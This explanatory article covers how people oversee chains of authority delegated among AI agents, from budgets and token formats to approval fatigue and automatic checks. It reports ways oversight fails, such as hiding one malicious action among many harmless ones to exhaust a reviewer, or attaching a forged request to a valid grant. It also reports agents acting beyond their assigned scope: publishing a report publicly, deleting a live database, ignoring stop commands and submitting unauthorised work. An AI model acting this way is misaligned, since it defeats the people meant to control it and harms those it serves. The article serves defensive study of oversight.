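# Overseeing delegated authority in machine-speed systems by monitoring delegation chains and scopes

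## What is a delegation chain, and what does it mean to watch one?

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority that connects an action by a piece of software to the person or organisation that first authorised it. These chains matter more now that organisations give work to AI agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a large language model inside a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts with a tool and observes the result. An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which can do the same, so the software that finally moves money or deletes a file may be several grants away from the person or organisation that first authorised the work, and may act faster than anyone can follow. Monitoring a chain means recording who gave authority to whom, how far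 that authority extends and how the agents use it, and intervening when the pattern looks wrong.

### A purchasing example

Suppose an office manager authorises agent A on Monday to buy up to $5,000 of supplies from three vendors until Friday. A gives agent B read-only search of the three vendors' catalogues and agent C authority to pay up to $1,000 in total to one of them, Vendor 1. Both grants end on Friday, when A's own authority does.

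The manager is the principal, the person (it could also be an organisation) on whose behalf the agents act. Each of the three grants is a delegation: authority that a principal or an agent gives to an agent, with limits and a duration. The authority scope of a delegation is what it assigns the agent to do, counted in actions, resources, amounts and time. Behind a payment by C stands the chain

manager → A → C → payment to Vendor 1

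and behind a search by B stands

manager → A → B → catalogue search.

The two chains share their first link and then split, so together they form a small tree. A lineage is a delegation together with every delegation made under it. The lineage of the manager's grant includes all three delegations, while the lineage of the grant to C includes only that grant. To find out what came of her instruction on Monday, the manager has to look at the whole lineage, because A's own actions are only part of what happened.

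Writers use these terms differently. *Bounded Agents* (2026) and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) call every member of the chain a principal, including agents. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls the human at the start of the chain the "subject". Writers also disagree about responsibility. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, treat delegation as a transfer of responsibility as well as authority, even when the recipient is an AI agent. Bucci holds that nobody can sanction an agent, so only the person or institution behind it can face consequences. On that view, naming the agent that paid is not enough, and the record has to lead back to the manager.

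A chain of authority also differs from a chain of causes. Suppose B finds cheap paper at Vendor 1 and C then pays for it. B's search helped cause the payment, but B gave C no authority to make it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) therefore separates the two structures and defines a delegation as a grant that outlasts any single run of the software. If C crashes on Tuesday and tries again on Wednesday, both attempts fall under the same delegation.

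Proof of identity also doesn't establish how much authority an agent has. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. For example, a valid login shows that an agent is C, but not how much C may spend.

All this assumes that someone recorded the grants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit delegation, which produces an artefact such as a credential or a policy decision, from implicit delegation, where the software infers its authority from an instruction or from the session it runs in. If the manager had just typed "get us some printer paper", A might have bought the same paper from the same vendor, but an overseer would have had no limit to check the purchase against.

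### Which grants respect attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that a delegation may pass on no more authority than the delegator holds. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes the rule checkable by writing each delegation as a list of six items:

d = (u, v, S, B, T, parent)

Here u is the delegator, v the agent receiving the authority, S the scope, B the budget and any obligations, T the period of validity, and "parent" the delegation this one derives from. For C's grant, u is A, v is C, S is payment to Vendor 1, B is $1,000, T runs to Friday, and the parent is the manager's grant to A. The grant passes if S lies within the parent's scope, T ends no later than the parent's period does, and B does not exceed what *remains* of the parent's budget. The table applies this test to the two grants in the example and some variations on them.

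| Grant | What the delegator holds | Respects attenuation? |
|---|---|---|
| A lets B search three catalogues, read-only, until Friday | Authority to buy from the same three vendors until Friday | Yes |
| A lets C pay Vendor 1 up to $1,000 until Friday | $5,000 for three vendors until Friday | Yes |
| The same grant to C, with no end date | Authority that ends on Friday | No |
| A lets C pay a fourth vendor up to $1,000 | Authority for three vendors only | No |
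| A lets C pay Vendor 1 up to $1,000 after A has spent $4,300 | $700 | No |
| C passes its whole $1,000 to another agent until Friday | $1,000 for Vendor 1 until Friday | Yes |

The grant to B passes only if authority to buy is assumed to include authority to search. Amounts and dates have a natural order, so $1,000 is clearly less than $5,000, but somebody has to decide how "search" and "buy" are ordered. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) makes the general point that attenuation needs a semantic ordering over scopes, and leaves that ordering to each domain. Two companies could therefore reasonably classify the same grant differently.

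C's transfer of its whole budget passes because attenuation only sets an upper limit, which even a careless grant can meet. As Bucci states the rule, a delegate may pass on everything it holds but never more. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that an agent pass on only the resources the sub-task requires. This is a version of least privilege, the practice of giving each actor the minimum its job needs.

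Checking each grant separately is not enough either. Suppose A, before spending anything, gives six agents $1,000 each. Each grant is within A's $5,000 budget, but together they total $6,000. To catch this, the system must either subtract each grant from A's budget when A makes it or add up spending across the whole lineage as it happens. *Bounded Agents* uses a version of the second approach. Its infrastructure carries the budget and the record of earlier actions along the chain and checks them before every new action, and the agents have no control over the calculation.

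However, Bucci allows an agent to combine the authority it receives with authority it holds from elsewhere. If C also works for the travel desk and may pay Vendor 2 on the desk's behalf, then a payment from C to Vendor 2 could be proper under that other chain. An observer who sees only the payment cannot tell whether it is proper.

### What C may do and what C can do

C was assigned one vendor, but the payment account it uses may be able to pay anyone on the company's books. This is the difference between authority scope and technical permission, which is what the system will let an agent do whether or not anyone assigned it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines P as the set of actions the system permits and D, a subset of P, as the set the agent's instructions assign. An action violates delegated scope if it changes something and is in P but outside D. Kanchi compares this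 to an engineer with access to live systems who restarts another team's service unasked, which counts as an incident even though nothing blocked the restart.

For C, the set D contains payments to Vendor 1 of up to $1,000 before Friday, and P contains payments to every payee the account can reach. A $400 payment to Vendor 2 is in P but not in D. Attenuation does not prevent this payment, even though A's grant to C was narrow. The rule compares one grant with another, but whoever set up the account determined which payees it can reach.

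Kanchi argues that the gap between permissions and assignments is common because organisations attach permissions to roles, which change slowly, but assign work by task, which can change by the hour, and no organisation rewrites its access policy for every ticket. Kanchi concludes that task-specific permissions are unachievable at scale, but the argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion because it relies on how organisations usually work, not on measurements. Tomašev and colleagues propose task-specific permissions for high-stakes work, issued when needed and valid only for the task. A credential could easily be limited to one payee and one amount, but permissions are harder to specify in advance for an agent that discovers what it needs as it works, so the gap will probably remain in those cases. In Kanchi's simulations, some language models used the gap and others did not. When an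 agent does use it, the access log records an ordinary successful action by an authorised account.

### Approval, enforcement and observation

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. How much of this a person can do depends on how fast the system acts. "Machine speed" here means that actions follow one another faster than a person can read and judge them. If B runs 60 searches a minute and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, the reviewer clears six and the backlog grows by 54 every minute. The same reviewer could easily keep up with C if C made three payments a week. Reid and colleagues treat speed and volume as a single risk factor, agent throughput that exceeds human review. They add that a failure can spread through a system of agents before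 anyone can intervene.

An overseer can approve each action beforehand, have software enforce limits, or watch the pattern of actions and intervene only when something looks wrong. Two events on Wednesday show how these approaches differ. In one, C tries to pay $400 to Vendor 2. In the other, C sends Vendor 1 eight payments of $120 within a minute, $960 in all.

Under approval, both events wait for the manager, and C does nothing until she answers. She can refuse the $400 request, but she may well approve it, because Vendor 2 is one of the three vendors on her own list and A was the one who limited C to a single vendor. The run of identical $120 requests would probably make her stop and ask about them.

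Under enforcement, a program checks each payment against C's limits and blocks any that break them. The $400 stays in the account if someone encoded C's own limit and not just the account's. All eight small payments go through because they are to the right vendor and under $1,000.

Under observation, C acts without waiting. The $400 goes out, the monitor finds that Vendor 2 is outside C's scope, and a person revokes C's delegation (withdraws it before Friday) and tries to recover the money. The eight payments break no limit, but they look odd because C has usually made one payment per order. An alarm after the third or fourth might prevent the rest, but it might also interrupt a legitimate order that Vendor 1 invoices in eight parts. The difficulty, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that this kind of monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions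 from merely unusual ones.

The literature often classifies these arrangements by the human's role. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), distinguish a person *in* the loop from a person *on* it. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their account, the process yields no output without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop is outside the normal course of events and can prevent, change or override the outcome. Baum and Laux reserve oversight in the normative sense for the person on the loop. By that standard, a manager who approves every payment is part of the purchasing process, and somebody else would have to oversee it. Here, oversight also includes approval, since it is the safeguard most people think of first. Automatic enforcement fits neither category, because the human contributes earlier, by writing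 the limits.

In practice, these forms of oversight overlap. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run freely until a risk signal halts it and calls for a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would likewise let routine work proceed within declared limits and call for manual review when behaviour looks unusual or costs pile up. Tomašev and colleagues also automate the intervention, immediately cancelling active credentials all along the chain when behaviour is suspicious. *Bounded Agents* enforces its rules using a record of past actions, which lets it reject forbidden combinations. A workable way to distinguish enforcement from observation is to ask whether anyone could state the forbidden thing in advance. A program can apply a rule such as "No payments to Vendor 2" to a single action, but detecting "strange" behaviour takes a history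 and usually a judgement. A monitor must also be able to act on what it finds, because without a means of revocation it only keeps records.

### Who does the watching

A governance actor is any party with a duty or a right to oversee a chain. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agents to work (the manager's employer in the example), and it can set, narrow and revoke the grants. The developer builds the agents or the models inside them, and so decides much of what the agents can record about themselves. The platform, such as a cloud host or a payment provider, runs the services through which agents act and may carry the traffic of many deployers at once. An auditor examines the records on someone else's behalf, usually after the event. A regulator is a public body that sets duties and can demand evidence that others have met them.

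*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can secure the safety of agents alone. In the purchasing example, this problem arises as soon as Vendor 1 uses its own agent to answer C. The manager's employer can still revoke C's authority within the hour, but it cannot revoke the authority of the vendor's agent. Unless the two companies have agreed to share records, it also cannot see who authorised that agent or for what.

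## Why not have a person approve each action?

An agent that takes one action a second, as B does when searching in the purchasing example, takes 3,600 actions an hour. A person who needs 15 seconds to review each action can review 240 an hour, so a single agent would keep 15 reviewers busy without a break. If A and C also worked at this rate, the manager would need 45 reviewers for the three agents.

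Many agents are slower than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use the company's Claude models, found that the coding agent Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. A person could answer every request for permission at that pace, so whether approval works depends not only on speed but also on whether people read what they approve.

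### What reviewers catch

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more direct test, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, a classifier that judges actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

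Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop reading them. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. These testers also would not have added much as a second check behind the classifier, because they caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

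Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so engineers may take more care with their own systems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Willison, a software developer who blogged about the figures, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points to the 11% that auto mode missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

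Evidence from reviewers at their ordinary work points the same way, though less dramatically. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

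People who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect that warnings would fix the problem, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

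Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved requests that did not reveal their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. In the small study behind *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants in future. An overseer who traces an action back to such a click can identify the principal but learns little about what they intended.

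In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Perplexity and Anthropic identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

Experienced users of Claude Code already rely less on approving each action. In usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. Of the interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing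 too much. The interruptions are evidence that people were watching, but only weak evidence that they would have caught a dangerous action.

### Why sending more to a person can be less safe

If reviewers tire, each request uses up attention that a later one may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard, a program that scores each proposed action for risk, lets low scores through and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. The test set contains 125 coding-agent actions that Turan labelled by hand, with a deliberate excess of hard cases. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C and then deteriorates:

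r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. With C at 25, that chance is 100% up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Each additional escalation gives the reviewer a chance to catch that action but makes her less reliable on all the later ones. When the guard escalates only the actions it rates most suspicious, the gain outweighs the loss. As it escalates more harmless actions, the loss eventually outweighs the gain.

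| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in this experiment. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and the curve allows no recovery after a rest. Results from Anthropic's testers give some support to the downward slope, but their catch rate began near 17%, not 100%. This evidence is too weak to justify setting a guard to 64%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also assumes a fatigue model, finds that the ranking of approval policies changes with the assumptions. It concludes, more cautiously, that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

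An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalates 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalates 26%, the attack only starts to work at about 100 harmless actions.

Reviewers' loss of skill over months may be a more serious problem than fatigue within a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reviews earlier research, argues that people who oversee automation and rarely do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it and the awareness of context they need to take over when something fails. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, building in deliberate pauses and preserving people's skills. Its evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation and from early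 studies of AI use, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain. The argument applies as much to observation as to approval, because someone who watches a screen for rare alarms gets even less practice than someone who answers requests.

### The case for checking before the action

Monitoring actions afterwards may still not be enough. Bucci holds that authority must be evaluated when the agent acts, because the conditions that justified a grant may have changed since. Unless permissions are checked and enforced at that point, they are only recommendations, and governance is reduced to record-keeping. Suppose the manager cancels the paper order on Wednesday, but C's credential remains valid until Friday and C pays on Thursday. A monitor would accurately record the unwanted payment, but a check beforehand could have stopped it, provided that the cancellation had reached the checkpoint.

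Speed strengthens the argument against having a person approve each action. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike of an AI-enabled intrusion that spread from one machine to another in 27 seconds. Nobody can read an alert, assess it and withdraw access in that time. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a gateway that would permit, modify or deny each action within a tenth of a second, but they have not tested it. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, argues more generally that accountability after the event fails once systems make thousands of decisions faster than any institution can reconstruct them. Rohde offers no data and favours continuous oversight while the system runs, which could include monitoring.

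These arguments mostly support automatic checks, not approval by people. Bucci lists fatigue among human approvers as a failure in its own right, because if every action needs the same verification, people grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. Bucci proposes matching enforcement to the consequences of the action. Electronic markets already do something similar by automatically checking orders before they reach the exchange.

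A series of individually approved operations can also add up to an outcome that nobody authorised, as Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but, as Huang notes, does not specify whether this oversight should apply to individual operations or to their combined outcome. Designers can reduce the problem by giving the reviewer more context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their cumulative consequences.

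Even so, when someone can state a limit in advance and a breach would do lasting damage, enforcing the limit is much better than having a monitor report the breach a minute later.

### Approving a class of actions in advance

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a middle position for software security. An accountable person defines an *action envelope*, a bounded class of actions that the machine may take at full speed, so one human decision made in advance covers many actions. Actions inside the envelope must be reversible on a timescale that the organisation can tolerate. A supervisor can halt them in real time and audits a sample afterwards. An action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

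In the purchasing example, the manager might let C reserve any stock from Vendor 1 if the reservation can be cancelled free of charge within 48 hours. C could then make and cancel reservations all day, and the manager would review some of them each evening. Payments would still need her approval because they are harder to get back.

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy to allow for an action: how bad an error would be, whether someone can undo it, whether the decision must come faster than a competent person could review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. Blocking a suspicious network address can go inside the action envelope if the block expires automatically. Merging code that controls logins needs individual approval. A human always decides whether to change the action envelope.

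Some usage data suggest this could make the workload manageable. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic found only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 3,600 actions an hour would produce about 29 irreversible ones, which a person could review in about seven minutes at 15 seconds each. But the estimate is uncertain, because a Claude model did the classifying, software engineering made up almost half the sample, and Anthropic judged each call in isolation, so it could not detect reversible steps that together had a permanent effect.

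Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving every action, but offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. Suppose a system takes 3,600 actions in an hour, and an auditor spends a minute on each of 60 drawn at random, recognising any fault she sees. If only one action is bad, she has a 1.7% chance of finding it, which is worse than even the tired testers managed. If the same fault occurs 100 times in that hour, she has about an 82% chance of finding at least one instance. Random audits are therefore likely to find repeated faults but usually miss isolated ones, which is why the delegated actions have to be reversible.

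A person could instead approve the agent's plan rather than each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to engage more with plans, although they may reject a plan just because they have changed their minds about the task. The agent may also not follow its plan, yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to the agent's behaviour.

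With an "Always Allow" button, the user also approves actions in advance, usually within much wider bounds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that such options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. The prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* attaches a specific boundary to every "Always Allow", whereas the system it was compared with allowed unrestricted use of the tool. Developers seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

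### When observation can replace approval

Observation can replace approval if the harm is reversible, it accumulates slowly enough for someone to stop it, and someone can act on the alarm. B's catalogue searches probably meet these conditions, but many actions that look equally routine do not.

Disclosure is the clearest case of irreversible harm. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A monitor would have raised an alarm only after the report was public, and deleting the page would not have recalled any copies. Deleted data, by contrast, may be recoverable if somebody prepared for the loss. When a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database in 2025, the owner got the data back because, as Ghanem notes, the platform had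 kept a snapshot.

Even reversible harm can build up faster than people respond, because the damage grows with both the rate of action and the delay before someone intervenes. Simple automatic limits on spending or frequency can make observation adequate where it would otherwise come too late. C's $1,000 budget caps the loss however quickly C pays, and a limit of one payment an hour would give the manager time to notice the second or third.

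An alarm is also useless to someone who lacks the authority, skill or means to respond. Ghanem suggests testing for this by planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them, and by timing how long it takes to halt the system in a drill. In a case Huang recounts, a researcher at Meta gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email, saw it begin deleting messages in bulk, and used her phone to send it several commands to stop. It kept deleting messages until she terminated the process by hand, which, unlike her commands, did not require the agent to follow instructions.

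## What records make a delegation chain visible?

If the manager wants to revoke C's authority on Wednesday, she first has to find out that C has any, because she dealt only with A. She can't rely on asking the agents, because a confused or hijacked agent may give a wrong answer. She needs a record of each grant that does not depend on what the agent using that grant says, and a way to match the record with what the agent did. Credentials, the data an agent presents to a service to prove it may act, already contain part of this record.

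### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth 2.0 is the web's usual method for letting one program use another on a person's behalf, for example when a calendar application reads someone's flight bookings. The program presents a token, a short file of statements called claims, which the issuer typically signs. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can swap one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published it as RFC 8693.

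In the purchasing example, C could get its token in three steps:

1. The manager logs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token about her. A "may_act" claim in this token can identify A as an agent that may act for her.
2. A sends the server the manager's token as the "subject_token" (on whose behalf) and its own identity token as the "actor_token" (who will act). The server checks both and returns a new token. Its subject is still the manager, and its "act" claim identifies A as the actor.
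3. A sends the server this new token as the subject_token, with C's identity token as the actor_token, and asks for authority to pay Vendor 1 only. The server returns a token for C, with A's entry nested inside C's.

C's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1791565200,
  "scope": "pay:vendor-1:max-usd-1000",
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": {
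    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

"iss" is the issuer, and "aud" is the service that should accept the token. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 5 p.m. UTC on Friday, 9 October 2026. The wording of "scope" is invented, since the standard leaves its meaning to each service. The limit works only if the payment service can interpret it. The top-level "sub" is the manager. The outer "act" entry is the current actor, C, and the entry inside it is the previous actor, A, so the chain is manager → A → C.

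Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors nested in the token are there for information. Suppose the company discovers on Wednesday that an attacker has taken over A. A payment service that follows the standard cannot refuse C's token just because A appears in it. A monitor can use that information to find every token that lists A and alert someone who can revoke those tokens.

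However, the nested entries contain less than an overseer needs. They only identify actors, so C's token shows that A came before C but not that A's scope was $5,000 and three vendors. This means nobody can check attenuation from C's token alone. The standard also leaves it to the server's policy whether the new scope must fit inside the old one. It doesn't keep the two tokens linked after the exchange, so if the manager revokes A's token, C's stops working only if whoever built the system arranged for that. The authorisation server handles both tokens during the exchange, so its log is a better record of the chain than any single token.

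A server can also issue a token that hides the chain completely. If A sends the manager's token without an actor token, the result is "impersonation" in the standard's terms, and the payment service cannot distinguish A from the manager. Even when the server lists the actors, the number of names may not match the number of grants, because the standard doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges a token twice should appear twice.

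Bucci makes the stronger criticism that only the authorisation server can read this chain information and that nothing protects it from tampering. This seems too strong for a signed token like the one above, because the payment service can read it and C cannot alter it undetected. But A and C have not signed the entries about themselves, so a reader has to trust the server's record of who delegated to whom.

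### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, A has to ask a server for C's token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that A could narrow by itself. A macaroon is a list of conditions, called caveats, followed by a short code. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key.

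The payment service starts with a key K that only it knows, and uses each code as the key for the next one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee is Vendor 1, 2 or 3")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "total at most $5,000")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 5 p.m. on Friday")

A receives the identifier, the three conditions and s₃. To delegate to C, A adds two more conditions:

s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "payee is Vendor 1")
s₅ = HMAC(s₄, "total at most $1,000")

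C receives all five conditions but only the last code, s₅. To remove the limit to Vendor 1, C would need s₃, which it never received and cannot work out from s₅. When C tries to pay, the service recomputes the codes from K, compares the result with s₅ and checks that every condition holds. This construction enforces attenuation, and the service can read both A's and C's limits in the same credential.

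A can conveniently create C's macaroon without contacting anyone, but this makes the grant harder to oversee. The company may not learn of it until C uses it, and might never learn of a grant that nobody uses. The conditions also don't show who added them unless someone writes that in. A macaroon is a bearer credential, so a thief can use it unless one of its conditions prevents that. Only the payment service has K, so only the service can verify the macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this as a clear disadvantage compared with public-key credentials.

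Biscuit, a later token inspired by macaroons, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The holder can still add restrictions offline, and verification fails if someone changes or removes one. According to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, verification is decentralised, so an auditor would not need the payment service's secret.

Macaroons also allow conditions that another party must confirm. The payment service could write into A's macaroon that every payment needs a fresh receipt from the company's audit service. C could not remove this condition, so a payment without a receipt would fail. This would record each use of the authority, but not the moment when A granted it.

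Neither kind of token tracks spending, so if A divides its budget among several agents, the payment service has to keep the running total. It can do this with macaroons because every macaroon A derives from the one it holds has the same identifier.

### What an outsider can verify

Vendor 1 receives an order from software it has never dealt with, and it needs to know whether a real customer authorized the order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens for this purpose. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the OAuth extension behind many "sign in with" buttons.

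The manager first logs in to an identity provider, which issues the usual token that identifies her. She registers A with the same provider, and an agent-ID token gives at least a unique identifier for A and possibly its capabilities and known limitations. She then signs a delegation token that refers to both tokens, for example by including a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if the token changes). Because her signature covers both references, nobody can transfer it to a different agent. The delegation token should also include an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has revoked it, and it may include an address where services can log what the agent does.

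A vendor that trusts the identity provider can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using. The vendor still cannot tell whether the manager would want this particular order.

The human signs the delegation token, so the design fits the manager's grant to A better than A's grant to C. A would have to sign the second grant, and the vendor would have to check that it falls within the first. The vendor also learns more about the manager than it may need. As a partial remedy, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which let the holder disclose only the claims a transaction requires.

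Scope is the hardest part to put into a token. South and colleagues distinguish tasks ("restock the printer room") from resources ("Vendor 1's payment account"). Ordinary software can reliably check whether an agent used a permitted resource, but open-ended tasks are difficult to write as rules, and natural language is too ambiguous to enforce alone. They therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation, with a language model translating the user's instructions into limits for the user to review. They leave the accuracy of the translation to future work, and users could be as inattentive in this review as in any other approval. An overseer can therefore expect a fairly exact record of what C may use, but a much vaguer one of what it is supposed to achieve.

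*Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the proposal, reports that prototypes had begun to appear, partly in response to earlier drafts. Most dealt with login and basic scopes, and few explored robust identifiers for agents. Many also relied on a person to approve each connection in a browser, which may not scale as agents use more tools.

### Binding the grant to the action

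A company can keep accurate records of every grant of authority and every payment and still be unable to tell which grant a payment used. Bucci describes a deployed system in which an adversary exploited this gap. The system signed the authorisation and the request to act as separate documents, and the adversary attached a different request to a valid authorisation.

In the purchasing example, suppose another office agent, D, can send requests to the payment service but has no authority to pay. An attacker who controls D copies C's grant and attaches it to a request from D to pay Vendor 1 $900. Both the grant and the request have genuine signatures. If the service checks only that the signatures are valid and that the amount is within the limit, it pays. Anyone who reads the log would then get a false picture of what C did, even though both documents are authentic.

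The remedy in Bucci's case was a single signature over both documents. ZCAP and UCAN, two families of credentials that holders can narrow but not broaden, have this built in. The grant contains the public key of the agent receiving it, and that agent uses the matching private key to sign the grant and the request together. D could not produce this signature because it does not have C's private key.

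Bucci lists five failures and treats the missing link between grant and action as part of one of them, authority without proper attestation. The table illustrates all five with examples from the office purchases.

| Authority is not properly... | Example | What a complete record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A gives C authority with no end date | The missing limit, as soon as A makes the grant |
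| Attested | C pays, but nothing connects the payment to A's grant | A payment without a grant |
| Enforced | The payment service checks C's authority only at the start of a session, and C pays after A revokes it | A payment dated after the revocation |
| Authenticated | A thief pays with C's stolen key | An ordinary payment by C |
| Interpreted | C buys photo paper when the manager meant plain paper | A payment within C's limits |

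Bucci argues that all five get worse with time, and they can also combine. If A's grants have no proper limits and nobody can reconstruct the chain, authority may grow with no way to show afterwards when it did.

A record of C's payment should therefore identify the manager's grant to A and A's grant to C, and include C's request and the time. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, add the conditions under which the agent used its authority and where in the chain the decision to act occurred. The record should also show the checkpoint's decision separately from what then happened. Bucci warns that otherwise an investigator can't tell an authorised payment from one that bypassed the check.

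Identifying the parent grant also matters when an agent serves several principals. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that revokes a single link between two agents and leaves a shared agent's access in place as long as another independent chain supports it. If B also searches catalogues for the travel desk, the manager could cut off B's work for her without stopping its work for the desk. A list of agents and permissions would not be enough, because the records must also show who granted each permission.

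Precise timestamps also help, but they do not settle every case. A revocation and a payment can cross in transit, a race that Bucci and Lu consider unavoidable. They recommend deciding in advance whether an action already under way may finish, and recording the outcome.

Bucci also describes a case that involved no payments or stolen keys. An AI agent and a human wrote a draft internet standard together and submitted it through an open GitHub process without the working group's authorisation. The group learned of it from an automated Slack notification. Nothing connected the record showing a valid contributor to the record showing an unauthorised submission.

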